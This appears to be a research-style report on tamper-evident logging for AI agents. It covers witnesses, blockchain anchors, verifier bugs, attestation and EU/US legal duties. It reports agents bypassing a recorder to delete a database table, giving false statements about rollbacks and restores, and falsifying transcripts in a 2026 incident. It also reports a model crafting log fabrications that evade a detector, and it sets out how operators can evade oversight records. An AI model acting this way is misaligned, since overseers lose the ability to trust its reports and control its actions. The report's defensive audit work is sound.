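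The draft also covers an agent's memory. Many agents save notes at the end of one session and read them at the start of the next, so anyone who edits the notes can change what the agent does. The registry stores only the SHA-256 hash of the notes, which the project calls a seal. Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "freeze: do not change the customer table", and the agent seals them on Monday evening. If somebody deletes the line overnight, the hash of the notes on Tuesday morning won't match the seal.

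The agent has to compare the notes with the latest seal, because an old copy of the notes would still match an old seal. An operator who holds the agent's key could seal the edited notes, but the log would then show a second seal with its own date. The project accepts that operators can direct their agents however they like, and claims only to make the interference hard to deny.

Anyone can export an agent's record as a file, called a dossier, and check it offline. The checking software must return one of four verdicts:

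| Verdict | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs are valid, and a witness whose key the reader already had confirms that the checkpoint extends an earlier one |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs are valid against a registry key the reader already had, but there is no such countersignature, so the dates rest on the registry's word |
| Unanchored | All proofs are valid, but every key came with the dossier |
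| Diverged | A proof failed, a key was wrong, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness saw a different one |

Requiring only one witness for the best verdict, "witnessed", is a weak rule. If the customer relies on witness A and the insurer on witness B, the registry can show each witness a different log, and both readers will get "witnessed" even though both witnesses are honest. Comparing what A and B have published would expose the fork, as the project acknowledges, but somebody has to make that comparison. The project calls the witnesses' independence the system's "security parameter", yet the draft doesn't name the witnesses or specify how many there are.

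### How the checking software failed

Two outside parties reviewed the project's reference verifier within a day, one by reading the code and the other by running it. Each found a different case in which the software checked a signature against a key included in the file it was verifying. A forger could have invented an agent's history, signed it and its checkpoint with a new key pair, and sent the public key along with them, and every signature would have been valid. The project then found that the default command in its documentation had the same flaw when checking the registry's signature on the dossier.

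The verifier must now accept keys that the reader supplies. If every key came from the dossier, the best result it may return is "unanchored". Similarly, a witness must not check a registry's signature with a key that arrived in the same response.

The reviews also showed that a witness's first look at a log could count as confirmation. A participant on the Sigsum mailing list explained in 2022 that two signatures from one witness show that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one, because the witness checked the connection, but that one signature without any history can't show this. In the toy example, a witness that had never seen root 82 would sign either root 40 or root 93. A registry can make a log look new to a witness by renaming it, and so can anyone able to delete the witness's saved state. The draft therefore doesn't allow first observations to be called "witnessed".

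When a witness rejects a checkpoint, it publishes a record that repeats the checkpoint's values and looks like a countersignature, except that it has no signature. Verifiers could mistake this record for support, so they must now treat it as evidence against the checkpoint and return "diverged".

The project found another defect in the arithmetic. To check a proof, the software repeatedly halved the tree's size using a bit shift. In some languages, including JavaScript, a bit shift keeps only the last 32 bits of a number, so it turns 4,294,967,297 (2³² + 1) into 0 instead of 2,147,483,648. The halving loop stopped before it had tied the old root to the new tree, but the final comparison still succeeded, so an attacker could forge both inclusion and consistency proofs with almost no effort.

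An agent that writes one event a second would need 136 years to fill a log of that size. But a dishonest registry can claim that size without having the entries, by writing the number into a checkpoint and signing it. The draft now requires ordinary integer division and a range check on every size.

None of these attacks required breaking a hash or a signature. The project ran each attack to demonstrate the defect, fixed the defect and published the failing cases as tests. But nobody outside the project has yet built a second verifier from the specification. For version 0.1, the project requires two independent developers to do so and get identical verdicts on a fixed set of files. Until then, an operator who uses the reference software depends on one code base that recently accepted forged records.

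### SCITT and the independent custodian

The 1F916 Protocol Project presents its registry as an instance of SCITT, the IETF architecture that Emirdag also builds on. The project cites SCITT as RFC 9902, but *Internet Documents* lists that number as a data model for network routing. The correct number is RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, was published under that number and defines three main roles. An issuer signs a statement. A transparency service checks the statement against its own published policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. A relying party later checks the receipt.

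Emirdag's April draft assigns these roles to the parties in a dispute over an agent:

| SCITT role | Emirdag's version | In the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Agent operator | The company that ran the agent |
| Transparency service | Independent custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour | A records company |
| Relying party | Auditor, regulator, insurer or counterparty | The customer's insurer |

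Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees that two relying parties can't see different versions of the log, but the draft assumes that the custodian is honest. Emirdag acknowledges that if the operator and the custodian collude, they can change the evidence without being detected by anyone who has only that custodian's receipts. Birkholz and colleagues forbid forks but leave the means of preventing them to each type of log, and a receipt only has to support an inclusion proof. A cautious customer would therefore also ask for witnesses, or for receipts from two custodians, which the architecture allows.

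The custodian's independence also depends on who pays it. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) makes the record format free to use but keeps the custody infrastructure of Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, proprietary. A custodian paid by the operator has a reason to please the operator, even if it has no stake in what the agent does.

RFC 9943 creates another risk for audit trails by allowing a service whose signing key has leaked to roll its log back to a point before the leak and continue with a new key. This is sensible after a real theft, but a dishonest service could use it to drop genuine entries and blame a thief. Anyone with a receipt for a dropped entry could show that it had existed. A witness would refuse the shorter log under its old name, but would treat it as a log it had never seen before if the service gave it a new name.

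SCITT is now specified in RFC 9943, which became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipts and became a Proposed Standard the same month, as RFC 9942. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the programming interface as in the final editing queue and one further receipt format as due for a decision on 17 December. It also lists 39 related documents, many of them proposals for AI agents. One is a second version of Emirdag's draft, dated 12 October, so the proposal is still active although its first version has expired. An operator who picks one of the agent formats today may have to convert its records later.

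### Public logs and witnesses in 2026

The big certificate logs have moved to a simpler technique. Older logs run a database that computes each proof on request, while tile-based logs publish the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, from which the reader's software computes the proofs. Any web host can store and cache these files, which makes the log cheaper to run. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* confirms that this large certificate authority has retired its older logs and now runs tile-based ones. Google's library for tile-based logs is now generally available, according to transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*.

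Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs Rekor, a public log of signatures on hashes. An operator could therefore submit a signed epoch root to Rekor much as a developer submits the hash of a program. The witness software listed on pkg.go.dev can take checkpoints from Rekor's first version, the Go language's checksum database and tile-based logs, and pass them to witnesses.

The witnesses are less mature than the logs. Google's team runs development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and was still preparing a production witness, according to transparency.dev. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists testing and staging witnesses, with a production one under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a server with "decent odds of encountering bugs", whose uptime alarms don't page anybody. These witnesses are useful for trying out a design, but an operator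 shouldn't rely on them when promising customers witnessed checkpoints.

The witnesses' limited capacity is another reason for agents to share a log. IPng's testing witness accepts ten requests a second. 3,000 agents would reach that limit if each had its own log and made a checkpoint every five minutes, whereas a single shared log would need only one request every five minutes. The 1F916 registry couldn't use these witnesses without changes, because it has its own countersignature format.

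Prices for witnessing are hard to find. Google's team invites anyone who wants witnessing with a service agreement to get in touch, but gives no price. With the large post-quantum signatures that C2SP recommends, a request and its response take up roughly 8 kilobytes, so ten requests a second would come to about 200 gigabytes a month, which a small rented server can handle. The larger expense is probably paying someone to respond when the witness stops.

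Logs have failed too, sometimes through simple mistakes. McPherrin (2024) asked for feedback on new logs at Let's Encrypt. Andrew Ayer, who monitors such logs, replied that one had an end date in 2026, apparently by mistake, and so didn't comply with Chrome's rules. Ayer had also misread the year and set his monitor to 2025. He noticed the discrepancy only when the monitor sent him alerts about certificates that were supposedly out of range.

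transparency-dev's *Releases* describes a more serious case, in which a bug in the log software TesseraCT mishandled certain certificate chains. Operators had to retire every log that had stored one, because an append-only log can't repair a bad entry. IPng retired one of its logs because of a TesseraCT bug. Witnesses wouldn't have prevented either problem, since they check only that a log has grown consistently. As with a Git log converted to SHA-256, the first entry of the replacement should contain the old log's last checkpoint, and witnesses should sign both.

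### Lower cost, but among named parties

The clearest advantage of witnesses is speed. Sigsum's developers planned in 2024 to collect signatures every five to ten seconds, according to a discussion on the project's mailing list. A signed checkpoint needs no further confirmation, whereas an anchor on Ethereum has to wait until its block is final. At late-2026 fees, anchoring every ten seconds would cost about $25,000 a year on Ethereum and $2,000 on Base, excluding Base's data fee.

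The saving is much smaller at five-minute intervals, where anchoring costs about $840 a year on Ethereum and $68 on Base. A registry that anchored 600 logs separately on Ethereum would pay around $500,000 a year, but it could combine their roots in one Merkle tree and pay $840. A company that has to find, vet and perhaps pay three witnesses could easily spend more than that.

The parties also have to agree on the witnesses. This is the main argument for a blockchain, although its readers still have to agree on the chain and the sender's address. The cryptography does not prevent an operator from setting up five witnesses under different names. A customer therefore needs to get the witnesses' keys from a source other than the operator, and to know who runs each witness, who pays for it, and who could delete its saved state. Witnesses with different owners may still share a cloud provider or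 a code base, and a bug like the one with 2³² would affect every witness that runs the same code.

The list also has to change safely. A registry that publishes a directory of witnesses could replace a witness's key with one of its own, so the 1F916 Protocol Project recommends signing any key change with both the old and new keys and recording it in the log. This works if the old key still exists. But if a witness closes without warning, the customer and the operator have to agree on a successor, perhaps during a dispute.

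Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who added such a log to a small key server with C2SP's public tools, says the log's operator stakes its reputation to give others time to check the entries. That may be enough for a software service with many users. But an operator facing a large compensation claim might accept the damage to its reputation, especially if only one customer would ever look at the log.

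For companies that already have a contract, witnesses can replace frequent blockchain anchors if the contract names the witnesses and sets the number of signatures required. Strangers have no agreed list of witnesses to start from. An operator who expects both kinds of reader can have witnesses sign every checkpoint and put one checkpoint a day on Ethereum, which adds about $3 a year at late-2026 fees. If all the witnesses later colluded, they could rewrite the current day's entries, but changing an earlier day's entries would contradict that day's anchor.

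## What can be missing or false in a well-anchored record?

Witnesses and blockchains receive only hashes, so anchoring a log does not show that it is accurate or complete. In the imagined dispute, the operator could get five witness signatures and an Ethereum anchor for a log that omits the deletion. Most remedies require someone other than the operator to keep a record.

### Actions that bypass the recorder

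Suppose the recorder sits in front of the agent's database tool, but the agent finds the database password in a settings file and deletes the customer table from its own script. The recorder never receives the command, so the log omits the deletion but still passes every check.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a similar example with invented records. A firm's agent sent emails with attachments outside the firm in March, and the firm wants to show that a person approved each one. The agent's log has valid signatures and a valid hash chain, and it lists three such emails. The mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which until another record shows who sent it.

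Zhao also proves that stronger seals can't solve this. Imagine two worlds in which the auditor has identical records. In one, the agent sent three approved emails. In the other, it also sent a fourth, unapproved email. Any rule that confirms the firm's claim in the first world will also confirm it in the second, where it is false. The signatures, chains and anchors are the same in both, so the auditor needs a record that the fourth email would have changed. Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough if the log of approvals is complete.

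Gaps also occur in ordinary use. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and usually also write the log. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the SWE-agent harness refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor its refusal. Refusals for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, but an investigator would still want to know about an attempted deletion. The researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness. They also had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

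The most direct remedy is a record held by a counterparty, such as the company that hosts the database. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such records routine. Each service an agent calls signs a receipt for what it received and did, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

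The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services have no reason of their own to issue receipts. A service could also collude with the operator, and an action on the agent's own machine may involve no outside service at all. Even where receipts exist, a log that holds twenty may give the owner only ten, and those ten will pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services publish each receipt in several logs.

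Another approach is to record below the level of tools. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) monitors an agent's file and network activity from inside the operating system and produces a signed bundle of evidence every second by default. This evidence would show that the agent's script had connected to the database, but it might not show which table the script deleted, especially if the connection was encrypted.

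### Estimating how much is missing

If several incomplete logs exist, their overlap can suggest how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the recorder's log contains 80 actions, database changes reveal 60, and 48 actions appear in both. The log contains 48 of the 60 actions revealed by the database, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all actions, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two sources together show 92 different actions, so about 8 are missing from both.

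Theodoro (2026) tested this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and if they count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target. The method also needs evidence from different kinds of sources. With only the two forwarded logs, which failed at the same time, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

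The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible change, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. In another study, an agent ran 86% of its 1,283 actions through a batch tool, and the logs recorded each batch as a single call. Nobody deliberately removed entries in the live test. Capture-recapture is therefore useful for finding ordinary data loss, but would be weak evidence against an operator who chooses what to leave out.

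### Entries that are false from the start

The recorder can write "approval: given" at 16:02 even if nobody approved anything. If the operator anchors that entry at 16:03, the false approval becomes as hard to change as a real one.

Dai and colleagues tested a simpler form of this. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. An anchor would have been valid too, since it would have covered the same false log.

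Their remedy is a second program, outside the harness, that keeps its own ledger. It records process starts, file changes, and the messages between the harness and the model. An auditor's software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Anything found only in the ledger may have been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log may have been invented. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These results are strong, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and a single operator ran them all.

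The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. A one-line correction then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. The researchers had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger of model messages. The ledger of processes still held the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An exit code wouldn't expose a false detail in the output of a successful command.

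The operator could rewrite the second ledger too, so that ledger also needs outside copies or anchors. In this experiment, the model's provider had stored all 708 calls from one set of runs, and its copies matched the ledger byte for byte. A customer could ask for the same comparison in a dispute if the contract gives it access to the provider's copies.

Labels that show where each result came from are an easier but partial remedy. The protocol in *PCM* (2026) labels an agent's self-reported results differently from results that come from a separate gateway. This prevents an auditor from mistaking the agent's report for independent evidence, but the report can still be false.

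### Events dropped inside an epoch

Suppose the deletion is recorded as event 37 in an epoch of 100 events. Before the epoch closes and its root is computed, the operator can remove that record, renumber the later events and recompute the chain, leaving no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their log alone can't reveal this.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing records if the recorder assigns them outside the operator's control, or if an outsider sees them before the epoch closes. The outsider can then ask about a gap, such as 36 followed directly by 38. But an action that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. In Theodoro's simulations, a method based on gaps in the numbering gave a correct interval about 94% of the time when records went missing one by one. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, this fell to 0.2%.

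Events can also disappear by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. In one configuration, the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs and lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain was still valid because the loss had only shortened it.

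In its normal configuration, the service saves each decision to disk before answering and refuses to answer if the save fails. Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. But saving each record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load. One customer's chain could handle a median of only 58.5 decisions a second if 99% of answers had to arrive within half a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a production server may be much faster.

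This arrangement also produces records of actions that never happened. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and in another 4,548 the answer came after the client's two-second deadline. An agent that must wait for permission wouldn't have acted in any of them. An auditor therefore needs a separate record of execution, such as the execution field in the Flight Recorder's events.

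Some operators will prefer to let the agent continue when the service is down. In Shaw's system, the client then saves a gap marker before the action to record that the call ran without a decision. The marker stays on the client's machine until the service can collect it, so an agent that can edit files there could remove it.

Receipts signed when each event is accepted, like those in the draft registry for agents, would make it possible to prove that event 37 was omitted, but they are of little use if only the agent or the operator holds them. The database company could solve this by refusing to delete a table unless the command comes with a receipt, and by keeping a copy of the receipt.

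### Anchors that wait for the outcome

An operator can also delay an anchor until it knows which version of events it needs. Suppose the operator closes an epoch after 100 events and pauses the agent just after the deletion, at event 37. It can wait for the customer's reaction, add an approval at 18:00 and then close the epoch. The anchor will be genuine, and the operator can say it was late because the agent had little to do that afternoon.

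A fixed schedule removes that excuse. The recorder anchors every minute, even if the epoch contains only an entry recording that nothing happened. This takes 1,440 anchors a day, which at late-2026 fees would cost about $11.50 on Ethereum or $1 on Base, excluding Base's data fee. A missing anchor is then a warning sign, but somebody has to watch for it, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out.

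The operator can still claim that the network failed. It can also anchor an empty epoch at 16:03, then add the deletion and its supposed approval to the 18:00 epoch as late arrivals. An auditor should therefore compare the time in each entry with the time of its anchor. The customer's contract could state that an entry anchored more than, say, five minutes late doesn't count as evidence of an approval. This rule would sometimes leave honest operators unable to prove a genuine approval, so they would need a backup route for anchors.

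Figuera suggests a related measure, in which chosen outside services must issue regular heartbeat receipts. The owner could then tell an idle agent from one that had lost contact with those services. The proposal doesn't yet specify how this would work. Heartbeats at 16:00 and 16:05 also wouldn't reveal a deletion at 16:02.

### Several histories, one of them shown

An operator who doesn't want to wait can anchor two logs from the start, one with an approval and one without, as described earlier.

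A hash chain makes this harder as the number of uncertain facts grows. If an operator stamps ten approvals separately, it needs only two versions of each, or 20 timestamps. In a chain, each combination of choices produces a different final hash, so covering them all takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 logs. That is still practical, because one Merkle tree can hold all 1,024 final hashes. With thirty approvals, the operator would need more than a billion logs. But few operators need every combination, and they can easily predict being asked whether anyone approved a dangerous command.

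Todd has defended this gap in OpenTimestamps as a trade-off. OpenTimestamps is almost free and easy to add to existing systems such as Git, whereas proving that a record is unique takes much more engineering. He also argues that a timestamp greatly limits who could have tampered with an archive, because few people would forge a page long before they knew of a lawsuit. This argument is good for a website archive with no stake in the case, but weaker for an operator that already knows its agent is risky.

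Besides naming the official series of anchors in the contract, the customer can require the recorder to send its latest root with every command to an outside service, which stores the root in its own log. If the service received the root of the log without an approval, the operator can't later present the log with the approval as the only one. The operator could still send different roots to different services, which would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

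### Entries written after a compromise

Anchors can't make new entries trustworthy once an intruder controls the recorder, so the best defence is to stop an intruder who takes over the agent from also taking over the recorder. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) notes that a recorder inside the agent's process shares the agent's memory and settings, and offers a recorder that runs in a separate process for untrusted agents. In *PCM*, the agent has no signing key, and a separate signer adds the time from its own clock.

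| Where the recorder and its key are | What a compromised agent can still do | What a dishonest operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Forge and sign entries | Forge and sign entries |
| On a separate machine that the operator runs | Bypass the recorder or send it false reports | Forge and sign entries |
| With an outside party | Bypass the recorder or send it false reports | The same |

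Blocking other network routes makes the logging program harder to bypass. Dai and colleagues confined one set of 84 runs to a network whose only exit was that program, and no outside connection succeeded. An operator with administrator rights could still open another exit, so Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting the tool gateway (the program that every tool call should pass through) in a trusted execution environment.

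This is a protected part of a processor that even the operating system can't read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what runs there:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the protected area.
2. It signs a statement containing this hash, with a signature that leads back to the chip's maker.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

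This process is called remote attestation. Each statement includes a new random number supplied by the outsider, so the operator can't replay an old statement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a program of this kind that handles all of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and returns a new signed statement with every response. Kulkarni, D K and Priya R go further in *Tamper-Proof Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision Chains* by holding back each output until its record exists and has a place in the sequence.

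Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of malicious code or bugs. Somebody has to audit the source code, and others must be able to compile it into exactly the same bytes as the attested program. Attesting the gateway also doesn't prove that the agent has no other way to reach the database. If the database password is in a settings file as well as in the gateway, the agent can still delete the table directly. The password should exist only inside the gateway.

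The hardware has weaknesses too. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes an attack on the memory connections of recent servers. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attacker puts a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard, and also needs control of the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the protections of all three chipmakers involved. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Schneier objects that such hardware should protect against physical access. An operator that owns the server has both physical access and administrator rights, so a customer should want the gateway to run in a third party's data centre.

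### True records of false statements

An anchored message can be authentic but false, as with the Replit agent's advice about the rollback. An agent might also report "the backup is restored" although the restore command failed.

*Epistemic Guard* checks such statements against the outcomes of tool calls. It distinguishes successful calls from those that reported an error, those the server rejected before running, and those during which the server crashed. Only a successful call can support an agent's claim that it finished a task. This check would catch the false restore message, but not a successful restore of the wrong backup.

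Approvals need similar care. In Zhao's example, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" under an employee's name, but the separate server that grants permissions has no matching approval. The log proves only that the chat program registered a click from that account. Even a proper approval doesn't show what the employee understood.

An entry can also be true but leave out too much to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

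### Can an anchor make a bad log more convincing?

Anchoring can make a bad log seem more trustworthy than it is. A customer who reads "verified on Ethereum" next to an approval may conclude that someone checked the approval itself.

The *Hearsay* experiments give some support to this worry. Three AI models read agents' logs and named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers altered some logs, the model best at telling them from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Human volunteers, judging by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. These results show that readers are poor at judging a log's reliability without help. The experiments didn't compare anchored logs with unanchored ones, so they can't show whether an anchor makes readers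 less careful.

In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Anchoring would have exposed any later edits and set limits on the times of events, which the investigators had to reconstruct, but it would not have exposed entries that were already false when captured. Brömme similarly concludes that outside anchors could have protected only records that somebody captured and anchored before the tampering.

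A narrow guarantee is still useful if the operator states it exactly. Zhao recommends specifying the claim, the period, the records and their writers, and the rule for judging them before anyone looks at the evidence. The auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In the dispute, instead of "our log is tamper-proof", the operator would say that entries 1 to 312 have not changed since 16:07, that they are the recorder's own account, and that the recorder covers only commands sent through the database tool. This would rule out an approval added at 18:00. The parties could then focus on who wrote the 16:02 entry and whether the database company's log agrees with it.

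## What does the law ask of records that cannot be changed?

The EU requires logs for some AI systems but does not require anyone to anchor them. EU data protection law also gives people a right to have data about them erased, which is hard to reconcile with storage built to prevent deletion. Before writing the first entry, an operator therefore has to plan how it will make part of a permanent record unreadable.

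### Logging duties under the AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in certain regulated products or for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that maintains a customer database usually would not. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops and markets a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. An agent's operator is usually the deployer and sometimes also the provider.

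The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

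Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the party controls, and data protection law overrides both if it requires something else.

None of the three articles mentions hashes, signatures or outside copies. An operator could satisfy their wording with an ordinary text file that it can edit at will. Emirdag maps his record format to Articles 12 and 19, but this shows only that the format could help meet those duties, not that the articles require it. Brömme warns against treating anchored evidence as proof of compliance, because an operator can faithfully document a badly designed control.

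He thinks anchors are more useful in incident reporting. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in some severe cases. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires an early warning within 24 hours. An operator that anchored an alert on Monday would find it hard to claim that the alert didn't exist until Friday.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

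The AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and, according to the text on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator that replaces its agent's model every few months probably shouldn't count on this exemption.

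The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office can fine a company that ignores the order. Such an order could cover logs the operator had planned to erase.

Companies that follow a European standard written for the Act can be presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 will supply the technical basis for logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 will connect it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is still listed as a final draft, and iTeh's standards catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of its European version.

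The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on log protection and privacy. According to the contents list, the clause fits on a single page, which it shares with the clause on storage and retention. That is enough space for a general duty to protect logs, but hardly enough for a detailed anchoring scheme.

### What a timestamp is worth in court

Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it isn't "qualified". If a timestamp is qualified, the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the timestamped data is intact. Anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence against it.

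Under Article 42 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, and must take the time from an accurate source linked to Coordinated Universal Time. A qualified trust service provider, which is a company under government supervision, must sign or seal it, or use an equivalent method. An RFC 3161 token can qualify only if it comes from such a provider. An OpenTimestamps proof doesn't qualify, because no such provider signs it. A court can still accept the proof, but the party relying on it will probably need an expert to explain how it works.

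A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers. Under Article 45k, a court presumes that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the correct, unique chronological order. Article 45l requires one or more qualified trust service providers to create and manage the ledger, so Ethereum and Bitcoin don't qualify. If an operator submits only epoch roots to a qualified ledger, the presumption of order applies only to the roots. Proving whether an approval came before a deletion in the same epoch still depends on the recorder's own hash chain.

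Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) have let a party in US federal court authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a qualified person certifies the copy through "a process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing hashes. The party must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

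In the imagined dispute, a forensic examiner could copy the log from the auditor's Git host, hash the original and the copy, and certify under Rule 902(14) that the hashes match. The operator's engineer could certify the recorder under Rule 902(13). According to the drafting committee's notes, certifying a computer's output establishes only that the output came from the computer. The opponent can still argue that the information is unreliable or hearsay.

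Neither rule gives an anchor special status. An anchor is still useful because the other side's expert can test it and could use it to show that the operator had rewritten a log before an engineer certified it.

### The right to erasure

Agent logs contain a lot of personal data, such as customers' names, email addresses and the identities of the people who approved actions. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people demand that an organisation erase data about them, for instance when it no longer needs the data. There are exceptions for data that the law requires the organisation to keep and for data needed in legal claims. The operator in the dispute could keep the relevant entries while the claim was open. Once the entries were no longer needed for the claim, that exception would stop applying, but any entries on a blockchain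 would remain there.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance on this conflict, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that very little changed from the April 2025 draft. The guidelines reject technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance. Under them, a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically an acceptable retention period, and if nobody designed the chain for deletion at the start, compliance may require deleting all of it, which no single operator could do to Ethereum.

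Under the guidelines, organisations should also favour permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, and document good reasons for any other choice. In its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026) lists objections to this preference, but the final guidelines keep it. The preference fits poorly with the purpose of an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose public chains so that parties to a dispute would not have to trust a ledger run by the other side. An organisation could reasonably document this as its reason for using a public chain, but it justifies publishing only a root there, not the log itself.

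The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data and generally considers a plain hash insufficient protection on a public blockchain. A hash made with a secret key or a long random salt is still personal data. But once the operator has destroyed the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that no copy leaked and the hash function remains secure.

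The guidance recommends a keyed hash as a proof of existence where an organisation has to put personal data on a blockchain, but later advises against registering personal data there in clear, encrypted or hashed form, because erasure requests would be so hard to meet. These passages are not entirely consistent, but an operator can follow both by keeping the salted hashes in its own log and anchoring only a Merkle root.

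### Why a hash hides so little

Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on every possible input. A nine-digit customer number has a billion possibilities. Suppose a computer tries 100 million hashes a second, a speed within reach of a single graphics card. It needs

1,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 10 seconds

to try them all. It can also compute the billion hashes once, store them in 32 gigabytes and look up every later hash almost instantly.

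The remedy is a salt, a random value that the recorder adds to the number before hashing. The log then contains H(salt || number), and the recorder keeps the salt secret and stores it separately. A 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

| What the attacker has to guess | Possibilities | Time at 100 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| Approval given, yes or no | 2 | Instant |
| Date of birth in the past 100 years | About 36,500 | Under a millisecond |
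| Nine-digit number | 10⁹ | 10 seconds |
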